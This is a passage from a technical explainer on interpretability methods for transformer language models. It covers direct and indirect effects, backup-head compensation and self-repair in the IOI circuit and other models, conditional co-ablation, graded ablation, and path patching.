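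Position also limits direct effects. The logits for the next token depend only on the final stream at the last position, so an activation at any earlier position can affect them only through later attention heads. Its direct effect is therefore zero, as McGrath and colleagues point out. In the IOI task, the induction heads write their output at the second "John", several words before the end of the sentence, so it has no direct effect on the choice between "Mary" and "John", however much later heads depend on it.

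### A persona study that subtracts

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, used both kinds of effect to study how personas change a model's answers. They worked mainly with Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice questions from the 57-subject MMLU benchmark. A system prompt before each question assigned the model a persona such as "good student" or "Asian student", and the clean and corrupted prompts differed only in the persona named. They kept the questions the model answered correctly with one persona and incorrectly with the other, and patched activations from the correct run into the incorrect one.

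A layer's direct effect was measured by subtracting its output from the residual stream just before the final normalization and adding its output from the clean run. The later layers had already run by then, so the change could not affect them. Subtracting this direct effect from the total effect gave the indirect effect.

In the derivation above, the component's vector and the later components' vectors enter the logits as separate terms of a sum if s stays fixed. The total effect is then exactly w·(c − c̃) / s plus the change in the later components' terms. That change is the natural indirect effect, and it is the same whether C has its clean or its replacement value. The subtraction is therefore exact as long as the mediators include every later component, the scale is the same in all runs, and the output measure is linear in the logits.

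Poonia and Jain's main measure, the change in the correct answer's logit minus the change in the average logit of the four options, is linear. Their other measure, whether patching makes the correct answer the top option, is a yes-or-no outcome that doesn't split into parts in this way. The scale s is a smaller problem. They swapped the layer's output before the normalization, so s could change, though probably only slightly because the prompts differ by a single word. Any change in s makes the subtraction approximate.

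Patching the early MLP layers (1 to 3) and the middle attention layers (9 to 11) had the largest total effects, but only MLP layers near the end of the network had any direct effect. They concluded that the early MLP layers act purely through later ones. In the first MLP layer, patching the persona word alone had nearly the same effect as patching every position. The architecture guarantees that an activation at the persona word has no direct effect, because that word comes well before the end of the prompt. The early layers' output at the last position also has almost no direct effect, which the architecture does not guarantee.

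### Holding the rest of the network at its average

Researchers often test a proposed circuit, meaning a subset of components that carries out a task, by mean-ablating every component outside it. This is a controlled design because the researcher holds the outside components at values chosen in advance, which are the same for every prompt regardless of what those components would have done on it.

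Removing a component from inside the circuit under these conditions measures an effect that is controlled only with respect to the components outside the circuit. Later components within the circuit still recompute their outputs, so the effect is not purely direct. For example, if the proposed circuit for the IOI task left out the backup name movers, they would stay at their average outputs and could not compensate for the removal of the name movers. The name movers would then look more important than they do in the full model. If the circuit included the backups, they could still compensate.

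In the toy networks, suppose the proposed circuit is A alone and the reference set contains the clean and the corrupted input. B's average is 0, so A's effect in the backup network is 2, compared with a total effect of 0.6 when B can respond. G's average is 0.5, so the reduced gate network outputs 3 on the clean input instead of 4. A's effect is then 3, which is between its effects on the clean input (4) and the corrupted input (2). A circuit test can therefore fail to recover some of the output because of the values at which other components are held, rather than because the circuit lacks information.

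Averaging over the clean input alone would set G to 1 and restore the full output of 4. But G would then carry information that the circuit was supposed to supply. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names to avoid this problem.

### The objection from two worlds

Many epidemiologists distrust natural effects. Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome for a patient who receives the drug but takes the amount of aspirin he would have taken without it. Naimi and colleagues call this a union of logically incompatible states, because no patient both gets the drug and doesn't. All causal inference has to estimate unobserved outcomes, such as how a treated patient would have done without treatment, but a trial can estimate the average of that outcome by withholding the drug from a randomly chosen group. No group in any trial shows the outcome Y(1, M(0)), because we never observe M(0)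 for the patients who get the drug.

Estimating a natural effect from data on people therefore requires a further assumption that links the two worlds. Roughly, the amount of aspirin a patient would take without the drug must be statistically unrelated to how he would respond to the drug at each dose of aspirin. The two groups of patients in the earlier example violate this assumption. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomized crossover trial, in which each patient receives both treatments at different times, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, later constructed a case in which the assumption is false and the estimated natural effect is wrong, even though every prediction that an experiment on those variables could check is correct.

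Naimi and colleagues also object that natural effects don't help anyone decide what to do. Women on hormone replacement therapy see doctors more often and have more mammograms, so doctors detect more of their breast cancers. A natural indirect effect would measure how much of the difference in recorded cancer is due to the extra screening. But no health service can give each woman who is not on the therapy the screening she would have had on it. It can only set a screening schedule, and the effect of the therapy under a fixed schedule is a controlled direct effect. Naimi and colleagues recommend that epidemiologists estimate controlled effects instead.

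Pearl replies that a controlled effect is the wrong quantity for some decisions. A manufacturer who removes the side effect that causes headaches wants to know whether the drug will still work. Patients will then go back to their usual aspirin intake, which varies from person to person, so the drug's effect with everyone on the same aspirin dose doesn't answer the question. Similarly, a United States court held that the central question in a discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. Pearl reads his definition of the natural direct effect as a literal translation of that test. In his 2014 paper, he writes that controlled effects suit policies that set a variable to a level, while natural effects suit policies that strengthen or weaken a mechanism.

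Robins and Richardson showed that the two sides disagree less than it seems, using an example based on Pearl's. A company plans to sell cigarettes without nicotine. Suppose that nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that nothing else in cigarettes affects blood pressure. A smoker who switches then has the blood pressure of a non-smoker and the other harms of smoking, so their outcome is Y(1, M(0)). Smoking now consists of two variables, nicotine and everything else, which always occur together in ordinary cigarettes. A trial of the new cigarettes can set them separately and so measure the natural effect. Naimi and colleagues accept this point but count it in favour of controlled effects, since the experimenter is now setting a variable to a chosen level.

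This split is not always possible. In another of Robins and Richardson's examples, nicotine acts on the same type of receptor in the neck, where it raises blood pressure, and in the heart. The body also produces nicotine. To obtain Y(1, M(0)), we would have to keep the cigarette's nicotine away from the neck receptors without blocking the body's own, which is chemically identical. Robins and Richardson imagine doing this with a tiny cage around the cells in the neck and a chemical tag that would let the cage catch only nicotine from cigarettes. Someone who thinks that causal claims need a possible intervention could reasonably deny that the natural effect is meaningful here.

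### What a second run settles

Estimation is difficult because nobody can rerun a patient's life. According to Robins and Richardson, Robins and Greenland had already described the experiment needed. The researcher withholds the treatment, records the mediator, returns each person to their earlier state, and then gives the treatment while setting the mediator to the recorded value. Returning people to their earlier state is impossible if the outcome is death.

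For a neural network, the whole procedure takes two runs:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save the output of every later component.
2. Run it again on the same prompt with C replaced, and overwrite the later components' outputs with the saved ones.

The first run doesn't change the weights, so the model starts the second run in the same state. The researcher can therefore calculate the natural direct effect for each prompt rather than estimate it, without any assumption linking the two worlds. McGrath and colleagues note that these conditions are almost the opposite of those in most causal research, because the researcher knows the causal model exactly, can read every variable, and can intervene as often as she likes.

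The split that Robins and Richardson had to imagine for nicotine is easy to make in a transformer. A component's output reaches the logits directly through the residual stream and indirectly through the later components that read it. A researcher can treat the output as two copies of the same vector, one for each route. The copies are identical in every normal run, but the researcher can replace only the one that goes straight to the logits. The natural direct effect is the result of this ordinary intervention on the network with two copies.

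A direct effect can be hard to interpret because the final stream in the second run combines a replaced component with later components that keep their original outputs. When the name movers in GPT-2 small are replaced, for example, their output is missing, but the backup heads contribute no more than usual. This mismatch matters little if the researcher holds all the later components and the scale fixed, because only the unembedding matrix reads the altered stream and the calculation is a plain sum. If the researcher holds only some of them fixed, the remaining components have to process a stream that ordinary text may never produce, and they may respond very differently than they do in normal use.

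Even when the arithmetic is valid, a head's natural direct effect is an attribution, measuring how much of the logit difference on this prompt came from the vector the head wrote. It doesn't predict the total effect, which is the result of deleting the head. A controlled direct effect with the other components frozen at their averages does predict the result of deletion, but only in that reduced network. An engineer could build and use the reduced network, which gives the effect the kind of practical meaning Naimi and colleagues want, but it isn't the model whose behaviour the researcher set out to explain.

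## Compensation: why direct and total effects disagree

On the clean input, A in the backup network has a direct effect of 2 and a total effect of 0.6. B compensates for the difference of 1.4, so the indirect effect through B is −1.4.

The same bookkeeping works in a transformer. Using direct logit attribution, a researcher can compute every component's contribution twice, once in the clean run and once with component C replaced, and see which ones moved. As long as the normalization scale stays fixed,

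total effect of C = direct effect of C − compensation

compensation = sum over later components of (contribution with C replaced − contribution in the clean run)

Compensation can be negative, because later components that relied on C may fail along with it. However, McGrath and colleagues found that total effects were smaller than direct ones in most layers of the model they studied and on most prompts. They had expected negative compensation to be the usual case, which would make total effects at least as large as direct ones.

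### The discovery of backup heads

Wang and colleagues came across compensation in GPT-2 small while checking whether they had missed any name movers. Each type of head in their circuit had several copies, so they mean-ablated all three known name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated their search for name movers in the ablated model and found new heads writing the answer directly. They named the eight with the largest direct influence backup name movers.

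A circuit can match the model's ordinary performance and still leave out the backups. In "Interpretability in the Wild", a reduced circuit without the backup and negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, whereas the 26-head circuit fell 0.46 short. But when the same heads were removed from both the reduced circuit and the model, the model did much better. The paper therefore also requires completeness, meaning that the circuit should still match the model after any subset of the circuit's heads is removed from both.

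The 26 heads passed this test for random subsets and for whole classes of heads, but a greedy search found subsets whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by as much as 3.09. Heads outside the circuit must have a large effect once those subsets are removed, so the eight backup heads are probably not the only ones that compensate in GPT-2 small.

### Whole layers in a larger model

McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in their Chinchilla model, on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with its output on other prompts and recomputed the direct effect of every later layer. For an attention layer m, their measure is

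compensatory effect = sum over attention layers after m of ΔDE + sum over MLP layers from m onwards of ΔDE

where ΔDE is a layer's direct effect after the ablation minus its direct effect before. The MLP sum starts at m because each layer's MLP runs after its attention heads.

Later layers responded to the ablation in two ways. In the examples McGrath and colleagues plotted, layer 20, an attention layer shortly after the removed one, increased its contribution to the top token, while the other attention layers barely changed. They called this the Hydra effect. Many late MLP layers normally write against the model's top token, which they called erasure, and these layers did so less after the ablation. Both responses raise the top token's logit and make the removed layer look less important, but only the Hydra effect involves a component doing more of the removed layer's work.

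For each layer, they then fitted a line relating the layer's direct effect on a prompt to the compensation after its removal. The fit was best at attention layer 23 of 32, where the line explained 92% of the variance in compensation. The slope, which measures the size of the compensation, was below one at every layer past 13, so compensation was only partial. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost logit, the same fraction that B restores in the backup network.

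The relationship broke down at both ends of the network. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, and the last layers had few later layers to respond to their removal. The source of the compensation also changed with depth. Attention layers contributed much more after early ablations, but at layer 23, where the relationship fit best, almost all of the response came from MLP layers erasing less, not from attention heads replacing the ablated layer's contribution.

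### Single heads on ordinary text

Factual prompts are a narrow set, and a whole layer is a large thing to remove. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated one attention head at a time on general text. For Pythia-1B, an open language model, they used a million tokens from The Pile, the collection on which it was trained, and they ran similar tests on other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and recorded the logit of the correct next token. Their measure is

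self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

where each change is the ablated value minus the clean one. For A in the backup network, this is −0.6 − (−2) = 1.4, the same figure as before. For a head with a direct effect of 0.5 whose removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

Most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. Many heads in the later layers of every model showed some repair, but the amount varied greatly between heads, and it also varied between tokens for the same head. On some tokens, the repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. For head 20.14 in Pythia-410M, the direct effect was often large but had no clear relation to how much the logit changed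 when the head was removed.

They had suspected that ablating whole layers caused the noise in McGrath and colleagues' results, but ablating single heads gave noisy results too. They concluded that no simple rule, such as "later components restore 70% of every late head's contribution", holds on general text. The 70% figure from the factual prompts therefore describes one model and one kind of input.

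Partial repair hinders the search for circuits less than full repair would. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components matter far more than the rest, so a large effect usually still stands out after repair halves it. The risk of missing a component is greater for heads with borderline effects, and on narrow tasks where repair may be complete.

### Normalization can repair a logit

Heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed self-repair. Pythia runs each layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel on the same input, so only the final normalization and the unembedding act on the output of these heads. The repair therefore had to come from a change in the normalization scale s.

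Let r be the final stream, L the unembedding vector of the correct token, and Δh the change in the head's output. The clean logit is L·r / s. After the ablation it is L·(r + Δh) / s′, where s′ is the new scale. Since L·Δh / s is the change in the head's direct effect, subtracting the clean logit from the ablated one gives

change in logit = (s/s′ − 1) × logit + (s/s′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the logit is 10, the ratio s/s′ is 1.02 and the head's direct effect falls by 0.5. Then

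0.02 × 10 + 1.02 × (−0.5) = 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31

The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component's output has changed. A 2% change in scale has this large an effect because it applies to the whole logit, including the other components' contributions.

The repair depends on s′ being smaller than s. Rushing and Nanda suggest that this is common because components tend to agree. The output of a head that predicts the right token points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream, and replacing it with an unrelated output does not restore the length. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was highest, the scale shrank on about 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, in the last layer, zero ablation raised the correct logit on some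 tokens where the head had been helping.

To estimate the normalization's share of the repair, they summed the changes in direct effect of all later heads and MLP layers and attributed the rest of the repair to the scale. The scale's share was about 30% of the ablated head's direct effect, on average across many layers. Before averaging, they limited each token's fraction to between 0 and 100%, because extreme values made the raw average meaningless. They note that, because of these limits, the result could also mean that the scale repairs more than the head's entire direct effect on about 30% of tokens. They treat the number as evidence that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement.

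### Erasure and copy suppression

Erasure, in which a later component cancels part of an earlier one's output, produces compensation without any backup. Rushing and Nanda give the example of an early component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. If a researcher sets the early component's output to zero, the later one has nothing to cancel, so its output also falls to zero and the logit drops by 0.3x instead of x. They call this loss of cancellation anti-erasure.

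McGrath and colleagues had seen compensation in whole MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda traced much of it to single neurons. They ablated head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, which comes just before the last MLP layer, and found the neuron that compensated most on each token. In most cases, this neuron had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation, even though the MLP layer as a whole usually raised that logit. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the layer, restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

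The neurons that do the repair vary from token to token, and no single neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens. Roughly 40% of the layer's neurons also changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out, so the strongest few explain only part of what the layer does.

Attention heads can do the same thing. According to Rushing and Nanda, McDougall and colleagues (2023) explained part of the backup behaviour in the IOI task by copy suppression, which they found in one attention head of GPT-2 small. The head lowers the logit of whatever token the model is predicting. When the name movers push the prediction towards "Mary", such a head writes against "Mary". When the name movers are removed, it has a weaker prediction to suppress, so its negative contribution shrinks and the logit difference recovers somewhat. The head follows the same rule in both cases, so it does not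 need to detect that anything is broken.

### Conditional co-ablation

Backups like B are hard to find in an intact model because they contribute nothing there. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when ablated as a component that never matters. No score calculated from those measurements can separate the two. Their method therefore measures each candidate head u before and after removing a chosen set S of primary heads:

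score of u = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S present

The size is a weighted sum of squared changes in all the logits, with weights from the model's clean probabilities, so the method does not require the right answer. In the backup network, with A as the primary set, removing B changes nothing while A is present but lowers the output by 1.4 once A is removed. With plain squares as the measure, B scores 1.4² − 0 = 1.96 and an irrelevant component scores 0.

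They tested the ranking on the IOI task. The primary set was the three name movers, and the correct answers were the eight backups that Wang and colleagues had identified among the remaining 141 heads. They scored the ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Ranking method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Best score from the intact model alone | 0.665 |
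| Size of effect with the name movers removed, alone | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| Growth in direct effect on the two names' logits | 0.971 |

The last method requires specifying which two names to compare, and it resembles the way Wang and colleagues found the backups, so its high score is unsurprising. As a check, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for ones whose removal disturbed the model about as much as removing the name movers. Conditioning on the 16 closest matches gave an AUC of only 0.40. The method therefore depends on which heads are removed, and not only on how much their removal disturbs the model.

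Showing that the labelled backup heads perform the repair requires a separate test. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether that rise mattered, Gong and colleagues kept the name movers removed and froze the backups at their outputs from the intact run. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight heads ranked highest by their own method instead lowered it by 0.90, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, though the random result varied widely. The top-ranked heads thus accounted for more of the repair than the labelled backups did.

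The method also makes a circuit more complete. When the circuit contained only the primary heads, its response to losing the name movers differed from the model's by 0.47. Adding the top eight heads cut the gap to 0.24. The evidence outside the IOI task is weaker. In tests on four kinds of heads, the score was positively related to the repair that freezing revealed in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the selected heads to a circuit for repeated text always worked better than adding random heads, but it worked better than adding each model's next-best induction heads in only five.

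### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that certain later components respond to an earlier one by a fixed amount per unit of its signal, whether or not anyone intervenes. On this account, ablation only reduces the signal, and components do not switch on to compensate. A single deletion can't test this, because it measures the response at only one point, which can't distinguish a switch from a steady proportional response.

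They therefore replaced deletion with a graded intervention. Take a neuron's activation on a prompt and on a matched prompt with the opposite answer. Let m be the midpoint of the two and Δ the matched activation minus the original. The activation at dose λ is

a(λ) = m − (λ/2) × Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its clean value, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 gives it the value from the matched prompt. Any replacement value v corresponds to a dose of λ = 2(m − v)/Δ. If a neuron's activation is 10 on the clean prompt and 8 on the matched one, then m is 9 and Δ is −2, so setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −9. Zero ablation can therefore move a neuron far outside its normal range, and the experimenter does not choose how far.

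The experiments used four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried over half of the verdict, between 52.7% and 56.6%. Ahmad and colleagues then chose other parts of the network, mostly single MLP neurons, whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. They call these parts directions, and they selected them before running any intervention. At each dose of the core, they measured a direction's contribution E as the fall in the verdict's margin when they replaced its activation with the value from the matched prompt. They found that

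E(λ) = own + γ × λ

where "own" is the direction's contribution at the midpoint and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. A negative γ makes the direction a "counterweight", because its support for the verdict grows as the core's support shrinks. A positive γ makes it a "relay", which passes the core's signal on.

Of 81 directions downstream of the core, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. One counterweight, neuron 7088 in layer 38 of Gemma, promotes the word "wrong". In the intact model, it lowered the correct verdict's margin by 1.42 on true statements and 0.72 on false ones. With the core at −1, it raised the margin by 0.47 and 0.61, because the core now pushed towards the incorrect verdict and the neuron still pushed against the core.

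They fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and tested them at +½ and −½, where the predictions accounted for 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. They acknowledge that other smooth curves could have fitted as well, and past −1 the response levels off. The magnitude of the response was also partly predictable from how closely the core's output weights align with the direction's input weights, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. These results cover one task and one answer position, and the ratio of 52 to 16 also depends on how they selected the directions.

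### Recruited or released

Compensation can be recruitment, where a component takes on extra work when an earlier one fails, or release, where a component that was already opposing the earlier one has less to oppose. The two can't be distinguished from total and direct effects alone. For example, if B's equation in the backup network is replaced with B = −0.7 × A, B opposes A all the time. On the clean input, B is −1.4 and the output is 0.6. Setting A to 0 also brings B to 0, and the output falls to 0. A's total effect is 0.6 and its direct effect is 2, so compensation is 1.4, all as in the original network. The difference shows up in B's clean value, which is 0 for the backup and −1.4 for the opponent.

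A's clean value is 2 and its corrupted value is 0, so the midpoint is 1 and the dose scale gives:

| Dose | A | B as backup | B as opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 3 | 0 | −2.1 |
| +1 (clean) | 2 | 0 | −1.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| −1 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 |

Between +1 and −1, both versions of B follow straight lines with a slope of −0.7, so both count as counterweights. A straight line in that range rules out a component that stays idle until half the signal is gone, but not one that responds as soon as the signal drops below normal. The two versions differ above +1, where the backup stays at 0 and the opponent counteracts the signal more strongly. Ahmad and colleagues tested only doses from +1 down to −7.

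In their data, not all the counterweights oppose the core in the intact model. The Gemma neuron does, but neuron 4907 in layer 24 of Mistral has the fitted line 0.095 − 0.093λ, so it contributes about 0.002 in the intact model and 0.188 at a dose of −1. It is a counterweight by the sign of its slope, but it behaves like a backup. The claim that compensators already oppose the core in the intact model therefore fits some of the 52 much better than others. The broader claim that the response to the core is a fixed property of the weights fits both kinds, since B's equation in the backup network is also fixed.

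Conditional co-ablation has the reverse limitation, because it can only find components whose effect grows. The opposing version of B has an effect of 1.4 squared while A is present and no effect once A is removed, so its score is negative and it ranks below an irrelevant head. The heads that Gong and colleagues found therefore all had effects that grew. Their results show that recruitment happens and that it supports the IOI answer after the name movers are removed, but not how much of all compensation is recruitment.

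The IOI circuit seems to contain both heads that contribute more after an ablation and heads that oppose the answer less. The backups' combined contribution was already positive in the intact model, at 0.57, and tripled after the name movers were ablated. The negative name movers opposed the name movers' answer in the intact model and weakened after the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues report that seven of the ten heads they could test in this circuit follow their line, all with negative slopes, and they interpret the backup effect as the release of an existing response. But a backup would also produce a negative slope. McGrath and colleagues' results also suggest both kinds of compensation, since an attention layer contributed more and MLP layers erased less after the same ablation.

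### Why the two normalization figures differ

Ahmad and colleagues also report that normalization explains at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined. This figure is not comparable to Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because the two are percentages of different things. Rushing and Nanda measured the repair from rescaling the entire logit, as a percentage of the ablated head's direct effect. Ahmad and colleagues measured how much of the change in one later neuron's contribution could come from rescaling that neuron's own output.

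In a single run, a change in scale can repair much of a direct effect and explain almost none of the change in a later neuron's contribution. In the worked example with a ratio of 1.02, the scale repaired 0.19 of a direct effect of 0.5, or 38%. If a later neuron's contribution moved from −0.4 to +0.2 under the same 2% change in scale, rescaling its original contribution would change it by only 0.02 × (−0.4) = −0.008. That is about 1% of the size of the actual change of 0.6, and in the wrong direction.

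The interventions differ as well. Deleting a component tends to shorten the stream, and this shortening makes the scale repair the logit. Swapping in a value from the opposite answer need not shorten the stream, and at large doses it lengthens it. Ahmad and colleagues say that their check does not carry over to deletion. The check covered only three prominent neurons, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, with 50 pairs of prompts per model. The 4.5% was the largest value at any dose, and the largest within the normal range of activations was 0.6%.

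Gong and colleagues ran a separate check that does involve deletion, holding the normalization at its clean values. The IOI backups kept about 80% of their growth in effect, and the AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983. Rescaling therefore accounts for a modest part of the backups' apparent growth, and had been adding spurious growth to other heads. All three results are compatible with normalization repairing much of the logit while explaining little of what individual later components do.

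### Why would a model compensate?

Nobody ablates a language model's heads in normal use, so using parameters to compensate for ablation seems wasteful. Wang and colleagues suggested that compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards redundancy. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary, but it may still increase compensation in models that use it. They conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks components, and that this "natural dropout" rewards robustness.

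Rushing and Nanda favour another explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, each layer refines a draft prediction in the stream, and several heads can do the same job. The earliest suitable head does it and writes a signal to the stream that the job is done. If that head is missing, so is the signal, and a later head does the job instead. When they gave the IOI backups the stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began copying the name. They also found heads that respond to their own output. Adding three times the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium back into its input reduced the head's direct effect, as one would expect if the output signals that the job is done.

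The hypothesis does not seem to cover every kind of head. Rushing and Nanda note, from only informal evidence, that induction and previous-token heads do not appear to be repaired. They add that circuits such as the S-inhibition heads involve specialized steps that later layers do not easily repeat. They also warn that some repair may be a side effect of ablation, since the change in scale follows from the arithmetic of normalization.

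Standing opposition needs a different explanation, because it lowers the score of the right answer even when nothing is broken. Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative name movers help the model hedge, so that its training loss is lower when its preferred name is wrong. On that view, the opposition exists to limit confidence, and compensation under ablation is a by-product. Compensation appears before instruction tuning. Ahmad and colleagues found that the counterweights they examined most closely in each instruction-tuned model also compensated in the base model it came from. In Qwen, these counterweights restored 22% to 27% of the lost verdict in the base model and 9% to 10% in the tuned one.

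## Path patching: effects along a chosen route

The IOI circuit almost stops working without its S-inhibition heads, although these heads have little direct effect on the logits. They work by changing where the name mover heads attend. Neither their total effect nor their direct effect would reveal this. To detect it, a researcher has to alter the S-inhibition heads' output as the name mover heads receive it, while every other component that uses that output still gets the clean signal.

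The result is a path-specific effect, the effect carried by a chosen set of routes through the network. Suppose component C has the clean value c and the replacement c̃, and let P be a set of routes from C to the output. Then

PSE(C, P) = Y(x) − Y(x | C = c̃ along P, C = c along every other route)

If P contains every route, the effect along P is the total effect. If P contains only the direct route to the output, it is the natural direct effect, and if P contains all the other routes, it is the natural indirect effect. In the backup network, A has an effect of 2 on the output directly and −1.4 through B. Deeper networks have many more routes, and the useful questions are usually about routes through particular later components.

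### Four runs of the model

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure such effects in GPT-2 small. The researcher picks one attention head as the sender and one or more receivers, each of which is either the final residual stream or an input to a later head. A head has three kinds of input: queries, keys and values. The match between the query at the position where the head writes and the key at each position it can read from determines its attention weights. The head then copies a weighted mix of the values at those positions. A sender can therefore change where a later head attends, by changing that head's queries or keys, or what it copies, by changing its values.

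The procedure takes four runs:

1. **Corrupted run.** Run the model on the prompt with three unrelated names and save every activation.
2. **Clean run.** Do the same on the IOI prompt.
3. **Frozen run.** Run the IOI prompt again. Give the sender its corrupted output and hold every other head at its clean output, but let the MLPs and the normalization recompute. Save the input that each receiver would get from the resulting stream.
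4. **Final run.** Run the IOI prompt once more with the sender back at its clean output. Overwrite only the receivers' inputs with the saved ones, and let everything after them recompute.

The effect is the logit difference in the clean run minus the logit difference in the final run, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

To measure A's direct route to the output in the backup network, the frozen run sets A to 0 and holds B at 0. The output falls from 2 to 0, so the effect is 2. For the route through B, the frozen run sets A to 0 and records B's input. The final run restores A to 2 but gives B the recorded input, so B becomes 1.4, the output rises to 3.4 and the effect is −1.4.

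"Direct" here means "not through another attention head". The frozen run recomputes the MLPs, so a change in the sender can still reach the receiver through any MLP between them. If B were an MLP, it would respond during the frozen run, and path patching would give a "direct" effect of 0.6 for A instead of 2. The frozen run also recomputes the final normalization, so in the earlier example where the scale fell from 10 to 8, path patching would give 1.75, whereas direct logit attribution gives 2. The gap could be larger in a model like the one McGrath and colleagues studied, where late MLP layers erased less after an ablation, because path patching would count the MLPs' response as part of the direct effect.

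Wang and colleagues concentrated on heads because only attention moves information between positions. They did not study the MLPs closely, though the MLPs matter. Removing any one MLP after the first layer made little difference, but removing all of them together lowered the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1.

### Tracing the IOI circuit backwards

They began at the logits, using each head at the last position as the sender and the final stream as the receiver. Patching any of the three name movers sharply lowered the logit difference, and patching either negative name mover sharply raised it. Path patching finds heads but does not explain what they do, so they examined each group separately. The name movers gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59, and the more weight they gave a name, the more strongly they wrote in that name's direction. To check that these heads copy names in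 general, they passed the stream at a name's position through each head's copying weights and then the unembedding matrix. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The next receivers were the name movers' queries. Patching four heads, the S-inhibition heads, along this route lowered the logit difference, and patching all four at once moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". To find out what information the four heads send, Wang and colleagues replaced their outputs with outputs from prompts that reversed one or both of two signals. This was ordinary activation patching, with everything later recomputed. Reversing the signal for the position of the first "John" lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99. Reversing the signal for which name is repeated lowered it only to 1.77. Reversing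 both lowered it to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", so they must get the position of the first one from earlier heads. Path patching with the S-inhibition heads' values as the receivers identified two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads. Changing only the position signal in these four heads' outputs produced at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, while changing only the names produced less than 8%. Path patching with the induction heads' keys as the receivers then identified the two previous-token heads.

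A head can have opposite effects along different routes. The duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 help the answer through the S-inhibition heads' values, but appeared to work against it through the S-inhibition heads' keys. A total effect would combine these effects.

Wang and colleagues also removed whole groups of heads from the circuit while holding every head outside the circuit at its average. The resulting effects indicate how much each group matters, but they are not path-specific, because the rest of the circuit responds to the removal.

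| Group removed | Receiver through which path patching found it | Logit difference left | Effect of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.62 | |
| Name movers | Final stream | 2.11 | 0.51 |
| Negative name movers | Final stream | 4.07 | −1.45 |
| S-inhibition heads | Name movers' queries | 0.24 | 2.38 |
| Duplicate-token heads | S-inhibition heads' values and keys | 0.60 | 2.02 |
| Induction heads | S-inhibition heads' values and keys | 0.97 | 1.65 |
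| Previous-token heads | Induction heads' keys | 1.31 | 1.31 |

The effects are approximate, because the intact circuit's value in the paper's main result is about 3.10 instead of 2.62. The name movers' effect is small because the circuit includes their backups. The heads that write the answer therefore matter less to the result than the heads that direct them.

The trace also led to the prediction that, if the model relies on detecting the repeated name, a prompt that repeats both names should confuse it. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary IOI prompts. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of these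 prompts without knowing the circuit.

### Giving each route its own input

Wang and colleagues' procedure tests one sender and one set of receivers at a time. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of routes from the input to the output. Wherever two later parts of a network read the same value, they duplicate the part that computes it, together with everything that feeds it. They continue until each route has its own copy of the input. Their example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, and skip connections like those of the residual stream:

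G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

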